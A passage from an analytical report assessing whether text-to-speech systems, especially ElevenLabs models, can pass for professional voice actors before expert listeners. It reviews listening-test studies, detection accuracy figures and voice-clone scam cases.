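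Because CMOS measures preference, an average near zero can mean that listeners heard no difference or that they heard one but disagreed about which version was better. Some of Li and colleagues' raters said the differences were negligible, but others noticed them, and one complained that some clips sounded like an actor auditioning for a role. In Varadhan and colleagues' discrimination test, described in the previous section, listeners did somewhat better than guessing on StyleTTS 2.

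On the lenient reading, the best systems of 2022 to 2024 were close to the milestone and may have reached it for short, plain sentences. Nobody had shown that they met the strict reading, which would require expert listeners to compare long synthetic passages with professional recordings. Li and colleagues describe one reason to expect trouble with long passages. If StyleTTS 2 chose a new style for every sentence, the passage sounded inconsistent, and if it kept one style throughout, the passage sounded monotonous. They compromised by blending each sentence's style with the previous one, which smooths the changes but doesn't determine where they belong, as an actor would.

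### Whether WaveNet made 2025 look too late

Someone who saw WaveNet in late 2016 had good reason to think the survey's forecast was too late. The median respondent had given the milestone only a 10% chance by 2021, yet within months of the survey a single paper had halved the gap between synthetic and human speech in English. Fifteen months later, Tacotron 2's MOS was almost level with a professional speaker's. Extending that trend would have put success before 2020. Tacotron 2 also impressed people outside Google. *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021) describes its voice as "deceivingly real" and close to professional recordings.

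But the trend was misleading, because voice quality improved faster than reading. WaveNet mostly solved the problem of making a voice sound human. It did much less for reading, because it left other software to decide how to say a name, which word to stress and how a sentence should rise and fall. Tacotron 2 still often got those decisions wrong. No system tied with a human in a side-by-side test on a public dataset until more than four years after Tacotron 2, and even that test used single sentences read by a volunteer.

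WaveNet was therefore a good reason to forecast an earlier date under the lenient reading, but a much weaker reason to change the date under the strict one. The results of 2022 and 2023 suggest that 2025 was a little late for the lenient reading. The survey item specifies a voice actor and an expert listener, which is closer to the strict reading, so 2025 was still a sensible guess after WaveNet came out.

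## ElevenLabs and the systems of 2025 and 2026 against human voices

The parity claims up to 2024 were based on preference tests with short clips, read mostly by volunteers. From late 2024, psychologists and speech researchers ran discrimination tests on commercial voices, most often those of ElevenLabs, a company that sells TTS online.

### What ElevenLabs has released

ElevenLabs (2026) says its first funding round was in 2022 and was announced together with its first model, Eleven v1. Eleven Multilingual v2 came out in 2023. Flash v2.5, a faster and cheaper model, followed in December 2024, according to LLM Reference's *ElevenLabs Text-to-Speech Models*.

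In June 2025 ElevenLabs released a test version of Eleven v3, which lets users write tags into the text to make the voice whisper, laugh or sigh. The Decoder's *Elevenlabs' Eleven v3 lets AI voices whisper, laugh and express emotions naturally* reports that the company said synthetic voices were held back more by a lack of expressiveness than by poor sound. That fits the history of WaveNet and Tacotron 2, which produced good sound before they could read text well. On 2 February 2026 ElevenLabs declared v3 ready for commercial use and said it made 68% fewer errors with numbers, symbols and technical notation than the test version, according to Blockchain News' *ElevenLabs Eleven v3 Latest Update*.

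The newest models, Eleven v4 and the faster v4 Turbo, date from 28 September 2026. Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) explain in *Eleven v4* that users can describe in ordinary language how a line should sound, or insert a tag such as "[said angrily in French accent]". The models support more than 90 languages and can generate a scene in which several speakers respond to each other. Murphy (2026) reports in *ElevenLabs Summit NYC* that the company also announced fine-tuning in November.

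ElevenLabs has disclosed very little about how its models work. Staniszewski and Dabkowski mention an "entirely new architecture" and a new method for capturing a speaker's identity, but explain neither. Outside researchers have to test the models as customers do, by sending in text and listening to the audio.

Staniszewski and Dabkowski also report that listeners preferred v4 to competing models in 65% to 81% of blind comparisons, and that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, ranked it first. Neither result shows whether v4 meets the milestone, because a model can beat all its competitors and still sound less human than a person.

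ElevenLabs' rivals include Google's commercial Gemini TTS and Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS, which anyone can download. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Qwen3-TTS fooled listeners more often than three other open systems, Chatterbox, XTTS-v2 and F5-TTS. Nobody seems to have published a test that ranks the leading commercial systems of late 2026 against human voices.

### What ordinary listeners can hear

Lavan and colleagues ran their experiments for *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* in October 2024. They compared recordings of 40 people from the VCTK dataset, each reading one sentence, with two kinds of ElevenLabs voice. The first was a clone of each speaker, made with Multilingual v2 from about four minutes of speech. The second was a generic voice, generated with the company's Voice Design tool to fit a given age, gender and accent. In each experiment, 50 listeners in Britain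 heard the clips one at a time and labelled each as human or AI-generated.

Listeners could hardly tell the cloned voices from the human ones. In one experiment they called 62% of the human clips and 58% of the clones human, for an accuracy of 52%. In another, the rates were 72% and 70%, for an accuracy of 51%. The generic voices were much easier to spot. Listeners called only about 40% of them human, and their accuracy was 70% in one experiment and 67% in the other.

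Lavan and colleagues also report *d′*, a measure of how well listeners tell two things apart that corrects for a habit of favouring one answer. A *d′* of zero means they can't tell them apart. For the clones, *d′* averaged 0.10 and 0.13 in the two experiments. A listener with no such habit answers correctly with probability Φ(*d′*/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a *d′* of 0.13 corresponds to about 53% correct. Allowing for differences between listeners, the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 54% in both experiments, just under the 55% limit used as an example earlier.

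Lavan and colleagues prepared the clips in a way that favored the synthetic voices. They removed breaths and background noise from all the clips and regenerated synthetic ones that had obvious faults. They reasonably wanted to imitate a user who checks clips before using them, but as a result listeners never heard the system's worst output.

Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, played the same clones to 172 people aged 18 to 30. After a short practice with labelled examples, each person could hear a clip only once. They were right 54% of the time (confidence interval 52.6% to 55.3%), so a small ability to hear the difference does show up with more listeners.

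ElevenLabs clones did worse in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, where 300 listeners reached the 64% accuracy given earlier. Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 speakers, using two recordings of each. The speakers recorded themselves through a web app, and the researchers left in the noise and hesitations that Lavan and colleagues took out. Some clips were spontaneous answers to questions. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 77% for unscripted speech and 57% for scripted. The scripted figure is more relevant to the milestone, which is about reading aloud, but the follow-up used only 25 clips.

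None of those human speakers took part as a professional voice actor. Varadhan and colleagues, however, used the voices of two professional actors speaking expressively, and tested the commercial systems ElevenLabs and PlayHT on them as well as the open systems described earlier. Listeners called the real actors human 70.7% of the time, ElevenLabs 69.9% and PlayHT 71.5%. Their accuracy in telling actor from system was therefore 50.4% for ElevenLabs and 49.6% for PlayHT, with a margin of error of roughly three points. They detected F5-TTS, the best open system in the test, much more easily, with 60% accuracy.

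This is the best evidence that any system has met the lenient reading. The listeners were native speakers, the researchers had told them which flaws to listen for, and the human voices were good. In a smaller test, 15 raters also gave their reasons for calling a clip synthetic. They marked 5.1% of the commercial clips and 2.2% of the human ones as flat or monotonous, so a slight weakness in delivery may have remained. But the clips were single utterances in a conversational style, so they don't show whether a system could hold a listener's attention through a chapter.

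| System | Human speech | Listeners | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs clones (Lavan and colleagues) | VCTK readers, one sentence | 50 per experiment | 51–52% |
| ElevenLabs generic voices (Lavan and colleagues) | VCTK readers, one sentence | 50 per experiment | 67–70% |
| ElevenLabs clones (Ivory and colleagues) | VCTK readers, one sentence | 172 | 54% |
| ElevenLabs clones (Barrington, Cooper and Farid) | Home recordings, about 5 seconds on average | 300 | 64% |
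| ElevenLabs and PlayHT (Varadhan and colleagues) | Two voice actors, single utterances | At least 30 | 50% |
| Qwen3-TTS (*Beyond the Benchmark*) | Recorded meetings | 3 | 64–73% |

Qwen3-TTS has two figures because it offers two ways of cloning a voice. Both figures probably understate its quality, since the real meeting recordings contained background sounds that revealed they were real.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), the largest study of 2026, analysed the judgments of 1,768 people on 138 kinds of fake speech. They correctly identified 71.2% of fake clips and 64.1% of real ones, or 67.7% overall, according to *Real Human?*, a blog post by ValidSoft, which sells detection software. That average may understate how convincing the best systems are, because it includes weak ones, and the commercial systems were among the hardest to detect. In 2021 people had correctly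 identified 72.9% of fake clips and 72.7% of real ones, so most of the decline since then has come from people doubting real voices.

No published discrimination test appears to cover Eleven v3 or v4, so the independent evidence on ElevenLabs is at least one generation behind its products.

### Experts, long passages and acted speech

King (2026), who has led the Blizzard Challenge since 2007, notes in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that researchers seldom report results from expert listeners and nearly always use short, isolated sentences. He does describe a 2024 contest in conversational voice cloning that used ten "professional" listeners, but they ranked the entries, which can't show whether any of them passes for human. The organizers' own system came first, which King finds somewhat suspicious.

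Forensic phoneticians, who compare voices for the courts, would be good judges. In *Forensic phonetic methods in authentic and synthetic sample comparison*, Wormald, Gibb-Reid and Hughes still describe the question of whether a recording comes from a known speaker or a clone as "emerging". There seems to be no published test in which audio engineers, phoneticians, voice actors or casting directors tried to tell a leading system of 2025 or 2026 from a professional's recording.

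Results from other kinds of experts are a poor guide to how well someone who edits speech for a living would do. Müller and Choong's participants who rated themselves as experts in information technology had a median accuracy of 72%, compared with about 67% for everyone else. Knowing about computers may help a little, or people who are good at the task may be more likely to call themselves experts.

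Someone with a trained ear could still do better than the public. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports changed brain responses, which suggest that the sound contained a difference the listeners had not learned to use. It is unknown whether years of studio work would teach someone to use it.

Researchers have begun to test longer passages, but they mostly compare one system with another. In *Audiobook-CC* (2025), listeners rated whole chapters, and the best version of the system scored 4.25 out of 5, against 3.88 and 3.72 for two rivals. The comparison had no human narrator. In *Emilia2* (2026), ten raters listened to complete long recordings and scored how natural they were. Raters of the English clips needed a score of at least 6.5 on IELTS, an English test for non-native speakers. That requirement is sensible for finding obvious faults,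 but it selects raters who are far less expert than the listener in the survey item.

*Human perception of audio deepfakes* (San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing audiobooks. In the experiment, 54 ordinary listeners, all native speakers of Spanish or Japanese, classified clips of audiobook reading and interviews as real or fake, with an average accuracy of 59%. Because they heard 80 separate clips, the experiment tests an audiobook style of speech more than it tests an audiobook.

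Synthetic speech is easier to detect in longer passages because the system has more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it makes a mistake that an expert would notice in one sentence out of a hundred. A five-minute passage has about 50 sentences, so the chance that none contains such a mistake is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. An expert who calls a passage synthetic only on hearing such a mistake would catch about 40% of the synthetic passages. If human recordings made up half the test and contained no such mistakes, the expert's accuracy would be about 70%.

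Current systems are prone to this kind of problem. King writes that they sound very natural but are less predictable and less stable than older methods. One reason is that they pick one of many possible readings at random, where older systems aimed for an average. He adds that many research systems handle abbreviations and similar text badly and make "silly errors" that traditional software would avoid. ElevenLabs' advice to developers suggests a similar trade-off, since it recommends v4 for audiobooks but still lists Multilingual v2, three years older, as the company's "most stable" model for long recordings.

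Acting is the other weak point, at least in open systems. *The Voice-Acting Actor* (Schuhmann, 2026) describes an attempt by LAION, a non-profit that publishes open AI models and data, to build a voice that takes direction like an actor. The model controlled timing well. A user could ask for a line of 3.4 seconds, a pause of 0.6 seconds and a sigh, and the median error in total length was 0.08 seconds. But the model handled strong emotion poorly. When the team asked for a feeling as intense as the top tenth of examples in its data, the result was around the 34th percentile. Four methods of further training aimed at that gap barely narrowed it.

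Those figures come from software trained to rate emotion. By 9 September 2026 LAION had published 2,000 pairs of clips for people to judge but had collected no votes. Two of the three listeners in *Beyond the Benchmark* found cloned voices flatter than real actors in emotional dialogue, which gives the result some support.

Varadhan and colleagues' result for ElevenLabs and PlayHT conflicts with this one less than it seems to. The systems they tested imitated an actor from a sample of expressive speech, and listeners judged only whether each clip was human, not whether the emotion suited the scene. A commercial system may also be better than LAION's. Eleven v4 is supposed to solve the problem of matching emotion to the scene, but only a test against actors performing the same script would show whether it does.

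### AI narration, voice scams and software detectors

Businesses already pay for synthetic narration, so the voices are good enough for some buyers at the price, but the milestone sets a higher standard. Lavan and colleagues note that people use generic voices like the ones they tested to narrate audiobooks and podcasts, yet listeners in their study could tell those voices from human ones about two times out of three. Publishers can also regenerate a bad line or edit the result by hand, and an audience may accept a voice it knows is artificial. ElevenLabs' sales are even weaker evidence that the milestone has been met, because the company attributes much of its growth to conversational agents for businesses.

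Cloned voices have fooled people, but in conditions that make a fake harder to detect than in an expert listening test. In January 2024, tens of thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Barrington, Cooper and Farid report that its maker used ElevenLabs, which offered cloning for as little as $5 a month. The call lasted 40 seconds, came over the phone and reached people who had no reason to be suspicious, whereas an expert in a listening test has good equipment and knows that some of the clips are fake.

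Even listeners who have been warned can fail to recognize AI voices. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people judged 16 scam recordings each and could barely tell AI voices from human ones. The sample was small, at 352 judgments, and the listeners had no special training in sound. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Groh and colleagues, which found that fake political speeches were harder to detect with a synthetic voice than with a voice actor playing the politician. Software can evidently beat an actor at impersonation, but the milestone concerns a different skill, reading a text well in one's own voice.

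Results from software detectors have little bearing on whether the milestone has been met, because the survey item is about a human listener. The detector Müller and Choong used was right 94.5% of the time, far more often than their human participants, but it may rely on patterns that nobody can hear. Speech can also fool a detector without fooling people. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, a standard detector flagged 1% of one set of Qwen3-TTS clones as fake and 17% of the matching real recordings, while human listeners picked out the real recording 64% of the time. The detector also missed almost two thirds of the F5-TTS clones, but those clones fooled people in only 1% of the comparisons.

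### The earliest date for each reading

On the lenient reading, the evidence supports 2024. In October 2024, Lavan and colleagues' listeners did little better than guessing on sentences from ordinary readers, and Ivory and colleagues later found only a slight advantage with the same clips. Because the survey counts a task as feasible up to a year before a lab completes it, the date could be as early as late 2023. If even the lenient reading requires professional actors, the evidence comes from Varadhan and colleagues' results, published in August 2025, though the same one-year allowance could put feasibility in 2024.

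As of December 2026, no system has been shown to meet the strict reading of the forecast. Showing this would require a test in which experts compare several minutes of synthetic narration with a professional's. Many systems would probably fail on difficult passages, given LAION's trouble with strong emotion and King's account of unstable output. Nobody has published such a test for Eleven v4, so it is unclear whether it would pass.
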